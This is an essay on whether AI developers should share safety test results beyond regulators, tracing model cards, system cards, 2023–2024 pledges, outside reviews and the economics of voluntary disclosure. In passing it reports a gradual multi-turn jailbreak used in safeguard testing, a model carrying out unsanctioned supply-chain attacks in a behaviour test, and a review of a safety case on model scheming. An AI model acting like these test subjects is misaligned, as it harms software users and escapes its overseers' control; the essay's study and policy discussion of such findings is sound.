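# Sharing AI safety test results with partners and the public, and not only with regulators

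## Safety evaluations and the people who could see the results

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could help someone cause, how well the model's safeguards hold, or how the model behaves when unsupervised. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run these tests before and after release. The tests matter most for frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. Sometimes a law requires the developer to report the results to a regulator or the public. Often no law applies, and the developer decides whether to share them with outside testers, competitors, customers, campaign groups or the public.

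### What the tests measure

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, testers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They test for many different things.

Testers use capability tests to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, runs simulated multi-step cyberattacks and measures how far a model gets. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

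In a safeguard test, testers play the attacker and try to get past the model's protections. In November 2026, Business Standard described an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A simulated user wants help with a romance scam and gradually presents it as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless on its own. The model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation.

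In a behaviour test, testers give the model a job, with no attacker involved, and watch whether it does anything unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the GPT-6 Astra model, includes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published its own test on 28 September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

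Both findings can be true, because the two tests put the model in different situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Still, a customer who had read only OpenAI's overview would have formed a rather different view of the product from one who had read only AISI's post.

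### Before and after the safeguards

To interpret a capability score, readers need to know which version of the model the testers used. Pre-mitigation results describe the model before the developer applies safeguards, and post-mitigation results describe it afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company has since replaced, shows why a developer needs both. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on both versions and grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation grade was medium or below. If the pre-mitigation grade was high or critical, the model needed correspondingly strong security against theft.

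Suppose two models are both rated medium risk after safeguards, but one was medium to begin with and the other was critical until its safeguards brought it down. Under those rules OpenAI could have released either, and someone who sees only the post-mitigation grade cannot tell them apart. A thief who copied the first model would gain little that a paying user lacked, while a thief who copied the second would have a critical-risk system and could very likely remove its safeguards. A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) would also be more dangerous on the second model. Post-mitigation results show what an ordinary user can get out of the model today, but a reader also needs the pre-mitigation results to see how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

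OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is an early public example of comparing a model with minimal safeguards, "GPT-4-early", to the version about to be released, "GPT-4-launch". The early version posed increased risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. The launch version was much safer in most cases, though OpenAI acknowledged that its mitigations were limited and remained brittle in places.

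The term "pre-mitigation" covers different test conditions. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, because its outside experts found the raw model hard to use. For its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test versions that it had deliberately trained for a particular misuse, to see the worst known case. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI can switch off the filters that developers put around a released model, and it did so in the cyber tests it ran in July 2026. It added that those test conditions do not reflect how the general public accesses frontier models. Pre-mitigation scores from different testers may therefore not be comparable.

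### Who could receive the results

Six kinds of recipient come up often. They differ in what they must keep secret and how they can use the results.

- A regulator has legal power to demand information from a developer or to penalise it. Its officials usually have a statutory duty to protect trade secrets, so a result that reaches them may go no further.
- A government test institute gets its access by agreement. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes AISI as a government research organisation within a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Such an institute keeps secret whatever its agreement with the developer covers. It cannot order a developer to do anything, but it can warn the developer, brief the rest of government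 and, within the agreement, publish.
- An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Its duty of secrecy comes from its contract. There are no common standards for what its reports include or leave out, evaluators told NPR, although some publish theirs in full. Publicity and persuasion are the only powers it has.
- A rival developer owes secrecy only if it has agreed to it. It has no hold over the company that shares the result, but it can check its own models for the same weakness and fix them.
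- A customer's obligations depend on its contract too. It can refuse to buy, restrict what its staff do with the model, or add checks of its own.
- Civil society, meaning researchers, journalists, campaign groups and everyone else without an agreement, owes the developer no secrecy. These people can check the claims, publicise them and press for action, and they cannot compel anything. Whatever reaches them also reaches anyone who wants to misuse the model.

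The regulator has almost all the power to compel, while civil society has almost all the freedom to talk. Partners, meaning the test institute, outside evaluator, rival or customer that receives results under an agreement, can say and do roughly what they negotiated.

### Voluntary, promised and required

People use the phrase "voluntary disclosure" for two things. A developer may publish test results it never promised to publish, in which case it can stop without breaking its word. Or it may publish because it signed a public pledge. Signing was voluntary, and the developer is usually still legally free to stop, but outsiders can compare its conduct with the pledge. Disclosure required by law differs from both because an official can enforce it.

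None of this determines who can read the results. A legislature can require developers to file a report that only officials will see, while a developer under no obligation can publish its worst result on its website. A system card, the report on safety tests that developers publish with a model, can contain some passages that a statute requires, some that the company had promised and some that its researchers simply wanted people to read.

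### The origin of model cards and system cards

The practice of sharing test results began with tests for bias and later extended to dangerous capabilities. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that released models came with little information about how well they worked and for whom. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition only after companies were using it. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, had started looking because commercial systems failed to detect her face.

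Mitchell and her co-authors, most of them at Google, presented "Model Cards for Model Reporting" at a conference in January 2019, which is why people usually date the idea to that year. The paper proposed releasing each model with a one- to two-page record called a model card. The card had nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats, and it broke down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

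"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) lists several intended readers besides policymakers: other developers, software engineers who build on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and people whom the model affects. Those affected might use the card "to pursue remedies". The paper did not require companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

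Meta shifted the focus of documentation from the model to the system around it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed "system cards" to show how the parts of a product interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) illustrates the reason with an image classifier, which may do one job in a filter for harmful content and a different one in a tool that recommends posts. Meta's first system card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. The company was already worried that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system.

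OpenAI adopted the name "system card" but changed the contents. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and links to an earlier card for DALL·E 2. The GPT-4 card gives the same credit but is no longer a short document. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at 60 pages. The card still covers bias, but also weapons, cybersecurity and whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. More than 50 outside experts took part, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of self-replication. OpenAI published the conclusion that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it.

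### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Until mid-2023, a developer that published such a card was following its own practice. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

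Two of the eight commitments in the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* dealt with sharing. Companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, with dangerous capabilities covered "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Companies also agreed to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* likewise treated sharing between companies and openness to the public as separate commitments.

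The meaning of "within scope" changed between July and September. In the July version, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, the commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released. A company somewhat behind the leaders could have launched model after model without having to report on any of them. By September, the threshold was the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, which closed that gap. Neither version covered a new model weaker than the developer's own best.

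The September drafters also added a condition that the exchange of information be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", so a confidentiality clause could override it. Nobody set a deadline for the public reports. This became a point of dispute when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recounts. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

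The second round of promises came at a summit in Seoul and is set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and others had joined by February 2025. The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do if it reached that level. The signatories also repeated the 2023 promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly.

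The Seoul text was more explicit than the American one about who should see what. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets out two tiers of disclosure. Companies were to tell the public how they carried out their commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detailed information that they could not publish with "trusted actors", of which the text names only the company's home government and a body appointed for the purpose. Other governments had no clear claim to that information, though their citizens might use the model just as much. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks.

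In Seoul, commercial sensitivity became an explicit reason for withholding information from the public. The 2023 reporting commitment made an exception only for results that would be irresponsible to disclose. In both cases, the company decided whether the exception applied.

### The position in late 2026

The law now requires some reporting. OpenAI wrote its public *Frontier Governance Framework* for "specific regulatory obligations" and distinguishes it from its current Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents reflect the division between required and voluntary disclosure that the 2023 pledges anticipated.

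Outside those obligations, developers still choose whether to allow outside evaluation and publish the results. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge at the White House to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". As with the pledges of 2023 and 2024, the commitment is voluntary, and the steps NPR reported include no promise to publish the auditor's findings. NPR also found no law that requires outside evaluation, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and in November 2026 Business Standard reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies building the models.

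## Why share results with people other than the regulator

Only a regulator can order a developer to act on a bad test result, so anyone else who asks to see one should be able to explain how they would use it. Advocates of wider sharing say outsiders can correct the tests, embarrass the company, inform lawmakers or choose a different product. Some add that people have a right to know about a risk even if they can't do anything about it. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

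### Outside experts find errors

A developer that tests its own model can miss flaws in the test and has little reason to look hard for them. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

Outsiders have found flaws in how developers test their models. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, took a set of hacking tests that Meta had published and redesigned the software the model used to attempt them. On tests involving a common type of memory error, the score rose from 0.05 in the original paper to 1.00. On a harder group, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Anyone who relied on the original figures would have thought language models were nearly useless at the first task. Glazunov and Brand could show otherwise because Meta had released the tests as well as the scores. They still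 thought the tools needed substantial progress before making much practical difference.

Careful reading of published results is sometimes enough to find a problem. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi writes that he realised after finishing a first draft that the data in OpenAI's card did not appear to describe the version of o1 the company released.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples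 and found two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software release led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed, with no stealth involved.

This objection to the premise is serious, and the reviewers could raise it only because DeepMind had published its reasoning. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research, so nobody outside the company knows whether the weak premise affected that decision.

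Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is the best test of the argument. (A risk report is a periodic document that sets out the evidence for and against serious risk from a developer's models.) In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met this threshold.

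METR, an outside evaluator, found several problems with Anthropic's survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw none would have given the same answer. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to them to clarify what they meant, which could have nudged them towards reassuring replies, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

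METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements in March. In April it sent two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. When METR published both on 8 May 2026, it still expected the correction to appear. The year before, according to METR (2025), Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review of it also went through several revisions.

The review found an error, which Anthropic was apparently going to fix, but the correction concerned one person's answer and the conclusion stood. METR agreed with the conclusion, though only because of its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. METR learned of the miscount from correspondence with Anthropic, not from the published report. The correspondence was under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.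 This is a stronger case for giving results to a partner who can ask questions than for publishing them.

Peer review had a similar effect on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. After comments from reviewers for the journal *Nature*, the company added details about its training data and the model's safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outside reviewers improved a document in both cases, but neither case shows a developer delaying or changing a model because an outsider found a fault in a test.

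### Public pressure where officials cannot act

However, public objections have changed a product. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card that described an unusual safeguard. When a request seemed aimed at building advanced language models, Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, when its restrictions on biology and cybersecurity applied, the user saw a notice and got a weaker model.

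Readers immediately found the passage on page 13. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that the hidden restriction would hinder academic research. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop that whole category of refusals.

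The outcry almost certainly caused the reversal, given the timing and the apology. A regulator who received the same card in confidence might have had no rule to apply and no particular reason to object, since the people who stood to lose were researchers and customers.

I would not expect every bad result to get this treatment, though.

The safeguard annoyed people who read system cards on the day of release. A risk to other people, described in technical language, could easily attract less attention. Anthropic also drew the criticism because it had disclosed the practice, which gives a less scrupulous company a reason not to disclose a similar one.

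### Evidence for lawmakers, and the California Report

Lawmakers who are deciding whether to regulate AI need to know what the models can do, and the developers hold most of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for publishing that evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li led the work. The final version, dated 17 June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill.

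The report is an example of public results reaching policymakers. To show that risks had grown since the veto, it quotes the companies' system cards and model cards. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If the companies had sent these findings only to a regulator, the academics advising the governor could not have cited them.

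Bommasani and colleagues argue that information should go to those best placed to use it. They say that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society "are often the first to identify technological harms", especially when government resources are limited, so policy should often favour disclosure to the public. They call the general approach "trust but verify", because developers know their own technology best but independent parties should check their claims.

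The report supports sharing results beyond the regulator with the history of other industries. By the 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they emphasised uncertainty in public. The first American rule, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying smoking "may be hazardous", the mild wording the companies had lobbied for. Much of what the companies knew came out through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

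The energy industry is a closer parallel to a developer with worrying test results, because its evidence also consisted of predictions. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence to act earlier.

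These cases show that a company can hold back what it knows for decades, but they are weaker evidence that publication would have solved the problem. The medical studies of smoking were public all along, and the industry still managed to weaken their effect. The report's third main case, the internet, is weaker evidence still. Researchers were warning about computer security in print by 1976, but too few people acted on the warnings. In 1988 a single self-copying program, the Morris worm, got into 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses remained afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is "necessary but insufficient", and they say they are not accusing AI companies of the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

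The report also describes pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes, to show that safety rules need not ruin an industry. These examples provide little evidence about the value of telling the public, since in each case the government set requirements. Pesticide regulation could even support the view that sharing results with regulators is enough, because officials evaluate toxicity studies themselves and review their decisions as the science changes.

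Courts can apply existing law where no binding regulation exists, as they did in the internet case, when the worm's author became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Transformer therefore overstated its point when it called transparency "the only viable check" on AI companies in the absence of such regulation. But litigation is slow and usually starts after the harm.

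Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can become more open without sacrificing other interests, because the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which a gain in one thing requires a loss in another. For example, developers would lose little commercially by publishing facts that their competitors already know. They already produce much of the information for internal use, so reporting it need not be expensive. This argument seems right for the easy disclosures, but it does not settle what to do with results that would help a competitor or an attacker. For those, Bommasani and colleagues recommend more limited sharing, with the government or with whoever can fix the flaw.

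### Customers and people exposed to the risk

Customers who can compare safety results can buy the safer model, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. Bommasani and colleagues hope for such a "race to the top" once companies publish their safety measures and someone verifies them.

Before customers can use the results, they need to know which model is inside the product, and the report points out that people may use an application without realising that it runs on one of these models. The results also have to be comparable. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. A competitor that scores 87 may be no better, but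 a buyer who sees only the two scores wouldn't know that. The department therefore wants evaluators to publish the uncertainty, the exact version and settings of the model, and any conflict of interest along with the score.

A large business or a government department can probably do this sort of comparison, but for ordinary buyers the argument is still mostly a hope.

A separate argument for telling the public is that people have a right to know about the risks they face. Someone who never uses an AI model could still be a victim of an attack that one made possible. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with tobacco and seat belts, where a person can do a lot to reduce their own risk. Individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. If a company imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, it seems fair that it should at least tell them. This argument supports publishing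 that a risk exists, how large it is and who its likely victims are. It does not support full disclosure, because fairness does not require the company to explain how to carry out the attack.

Biosecurity experts and hospitals can prepare for a danger only if they hear about it. Wildeford told Transformer that companies should disclose a dangerous capability soon after noticing it, to give the public longer to prepare. A system card published with the model, or weeks later, comes too late to provide that extra time.

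### What a regulator would miss

Even if a regulator received every result, it would still need people who could read them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, reporting systems work well only when agencies have the staff and resources to review what comes in. That can be expensive. The American government's mandatory system for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. They argue that thousands of people outside government are willing to test models, and that their backgrounds are much more varied than those of any official team.

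A regulator's authority also ends at a border, while people use the same model in many countries. A confidential filing in one country doesn't help officials or users in the others. Other companies may need the results too, because a flaw in one system often appears in others built with similar data or designs, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. At present, people who find a flaw may email just one developer, and nobody else hears of it. Researchers at the institute have proposed a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. A regulator could pass warnings on, but only if the law allows it, and only to companies it knows about.

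The regulator would depend on the developer, too, because it learns the results of tests that the company chose and designed. Anthropic stated that no survey participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. An official who had received only that statement would have had no reason to suspect that the survey grouped together every probability below 50%. METR could judge the claim partly because it had tested the model itself. An official who needs a company's goodwill to get the next report may also hesitate to challenge this one.

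More money and stronger legal powers would help with the staffing and the dependence. They would not do much about the border.

### The case for telling officials alone

The best argument for confidential reporting is that companies will say more. A manager who expects a document to be quoted in the press or in a lawsuit has reason to make it vague. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, and accident investigators offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to come forward. Bommasani and colleagues cite both practices and accept that reports of harm from AI could be confidential where they contain proprietary information.

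Anthropic's work with METR also suggests that a partner can see more than a company would publish. For its reviews in 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic seems unlikely to publish all of that. Criticism can also discourage companies from publishing at all, a risk that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* acknowledges about its own findings.

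Some companies disclose embarrassing facts in public. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic revealed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also used the report to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) says he had been sceptical of these reports but now sees value in them, provided the company is not silently leaving out the worst, because it revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

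One company's candour doesn't show what the others would do, and nobody outside can check whether Zvi's condition holds. Candour is therefore still a reason to have a confidential channel, but a poor reason to share results only through it. NASA does not regulate airlines, and METR has no power over Anthropic, so neither example shows that people are most candid with the body that can punish them. The lessons from a confidential report can also be shared without identifying the person who made it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies.

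Some details are too dangerous to publish, as supporters of confidential reporting argue. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards, or a test set with correct answers about making weapons, should go only to people who need it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada accepts this but keeps transparency as the default. It distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer that has to fix the problem. It says evaluators can describe how they built and checked a test even when the questions are secret.

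The remaining objection is that hardly any outsiders can make sense of the results. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months. One independent analyst, quoted by Transformer, could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of high risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either.

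That last complaint is itself a useful finding, because it suggests that the test could not measure what it was supposed to measure. Publication also needs only a few competent readers, who can explain a result to the rest, as they did with page 13 of the Fable card. But a capable official with the power to demand the underlying data would have an advantage over all of them. The public could not discover from Anthropic's summary of its survey that one of the 16 had never answered the question.

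## When a company will publish a bad result of its own accord

In 1981 two economists showed that, under strict conditions, a company would publish bad results even where no law requires it, because its customers would assume something worse if it kept quiet. AI developers do not meet all of those conditions.

### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a man selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that he has counted them. He cannot get away with lying, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can make a vague promise, such as "at least three", or say nothing.

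If a seller doesn't say how many apples are in a box, a buyer can reason that it is probably empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised at least three and got a better price. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who knows that buyers think this way does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

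A company may publish a bad result because readers would assume something worse if it stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose that many firms have each tested a product and learned its safety, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and that each firm wants its product to look as safe as possible. If every firm kept quiet, readers would assume each product was average, at 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better by publishing. The firms still silent would then average 0.25, which gives every firm above 0.25 a reason to publish too. A firm at 0.3 would therefore publish, even though its result places it in the bottom third of the market. After nine such rounds, readers would put a silent firm at about 0.001. Only the least safe firm gains nothing by publishing, and readers can identify it because all the others have published.

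Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about his product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom had regulators in mind as well as shoppers, so the reasoning applies to any reader whose decision matters to the company.

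Grossman deliberately chose a hard case. His seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so neither rivalry nor reputation pushes him to be open. If the argument holds even then, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. It depends on several assumptions, though:

- Disclosure costs the firm nothing.
- Readers can verify what the firm discloses, so it can be vague but cannot lie.
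- Readers know that the firm has the result.
- Readers can take in everything the firm discloses, and they treat silence as bad news.
- The firm gains when readers think its product is safer.

### When nobody knows whether the firm has tested

Outsiders cannot tell a firm that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a bad result. Milgrom avoided this problem by assuming that the buyer can in effect check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study the case where the buyer cannot verify which results the seller has, and the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published a model of such a case in 1985.

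Let p be the chance that a firm has tested, and suppose that tested firms publish any result above some level t and hide the rest. Out of all firms, a share 1 − p have no result, and their average safety is 0.5. A share pt have a result below t, and their average safety is t/2. The average safety of all the silent firms is therefore

((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt).

Sensible readers will put a silent firm at exactly this average. A firm whose result is t gets t if it publishes, and because t is the dividing line, it must do equally well by keeping quiet. So the average must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

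t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Chance that a firm has tested (p) | Tested firms hide results below (t) | Share of all firms hiding a result | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |

As testing becomes more common, a silent firm is more likely to be hiding a bad result. About three in ten silent firms are hiding one when half of all firms test, and about two-thirds are when nine in ten test. Yet the total number of hidden results barely changes, because the extra tests also turn up more bad results to hide. Unravelling, in which firms end up disclosing even their bad results, is complete only when readers are certain that every firm has tested. If readers are 99% sure that any given firm has tested, 9% of firms still hide a bad result.

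Readers also underrate the products of firms that have not tested. These products are average, at 0.5, but when half of firms test, readers rate them at 0.41 because they can't tell untested firms from firms that are hiding bad results.

### When publication is costly

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied firms that must pay to disclose. Suppose now that every firm has tested and readers know it, but publishing costs c, measured on the same scale as safety. A firm with result q ends up with q − c if it publishes. If all firms below t don't publish, readers assume each has the group's average result, t/2. A firm with result t does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

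If publishing has a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms therefore stay silent, and at a cost of 0.25, the bottom half do. At 0.5 or above, even the safest firm gains nothing by publishing. The silent group is twice as large as the cost alone might suggest because outsiders judge every silent firm by the group's average. When the cost is 0.1, a firm at 0.15 would end up with 0.05 if it published, but it is valued at 0.1 if it stays silent.

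In this model, unlike Dye's, readers know that every silent firm has a bad result, but they cannot tell how bad. If the cost is 0.1, they cannot distinguish a firm with a result of 0.19 from one with a result of 0.01. For a dangerous product, that may be the difference people most need to know.

The model also assumes that the drawbacks of publishing are the same for every firm. In practice they are probably greater for a bad result, because it invites criticism and may help an attacker. That would make firms with the worst results even less likely to publish them.

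### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

The unravelling argument holds only if readers are suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to act and receivers what they believed.

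Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would reveal nearly everything. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those expectations.

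In a small extension of the model, even a few trusting readers let firms with poor results stay silent. Suppose that every firm has tested and disclosure is free, but a share n of readers treat a silent firm as average, at 0.5. The rest correctly put it at t/2. A silent firm's average reputation is then n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, and setting that equal to t gives the threshold t = n/(1 + n). Firms below 0.17 stay silent if a fifth of readers are trusting, and firms below 0.33 do if half are.

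A game of this kind is good evidence that people often fail to draw the sceptical conclusion unprompted. It is weaker evidence about professional analysts, who read system cards for a living and know which tests to expect. The condition about feedback is still worrying for AI, because someone who assumes a missing test was an oversight may never find out the result, and so has little chance to learn to be more suspicious.

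Even very suspicious readers have limited time. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's results. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the others are no better than the worst he has seen. If a developer has run 20 tests and a customer will look at five, the customer sees the best five. He knows the other 15 are no better than these, but not which of them went badly or by how much.

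### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Firms that will not publish bad results voluntarily could be required to, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a firm that has to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test its products.

In the model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so testing has a limited downside. A duty to disclose removes that protection. It also makes staying untested less damaging, because customers take silence to mean that the firm has no result, whereas under voluntary disclosure they suspect an untested firm of hiding a bad result. For both reasons, a test is worth less to the firm under a duty to disclose, and fewer firms will pay for one.

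Whether this outweighs the benefit of openness depends on the market. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples that differ only in how likely the product is to be dangerous. In both, nine-tenths of customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. Using it causes the customer harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the rest.

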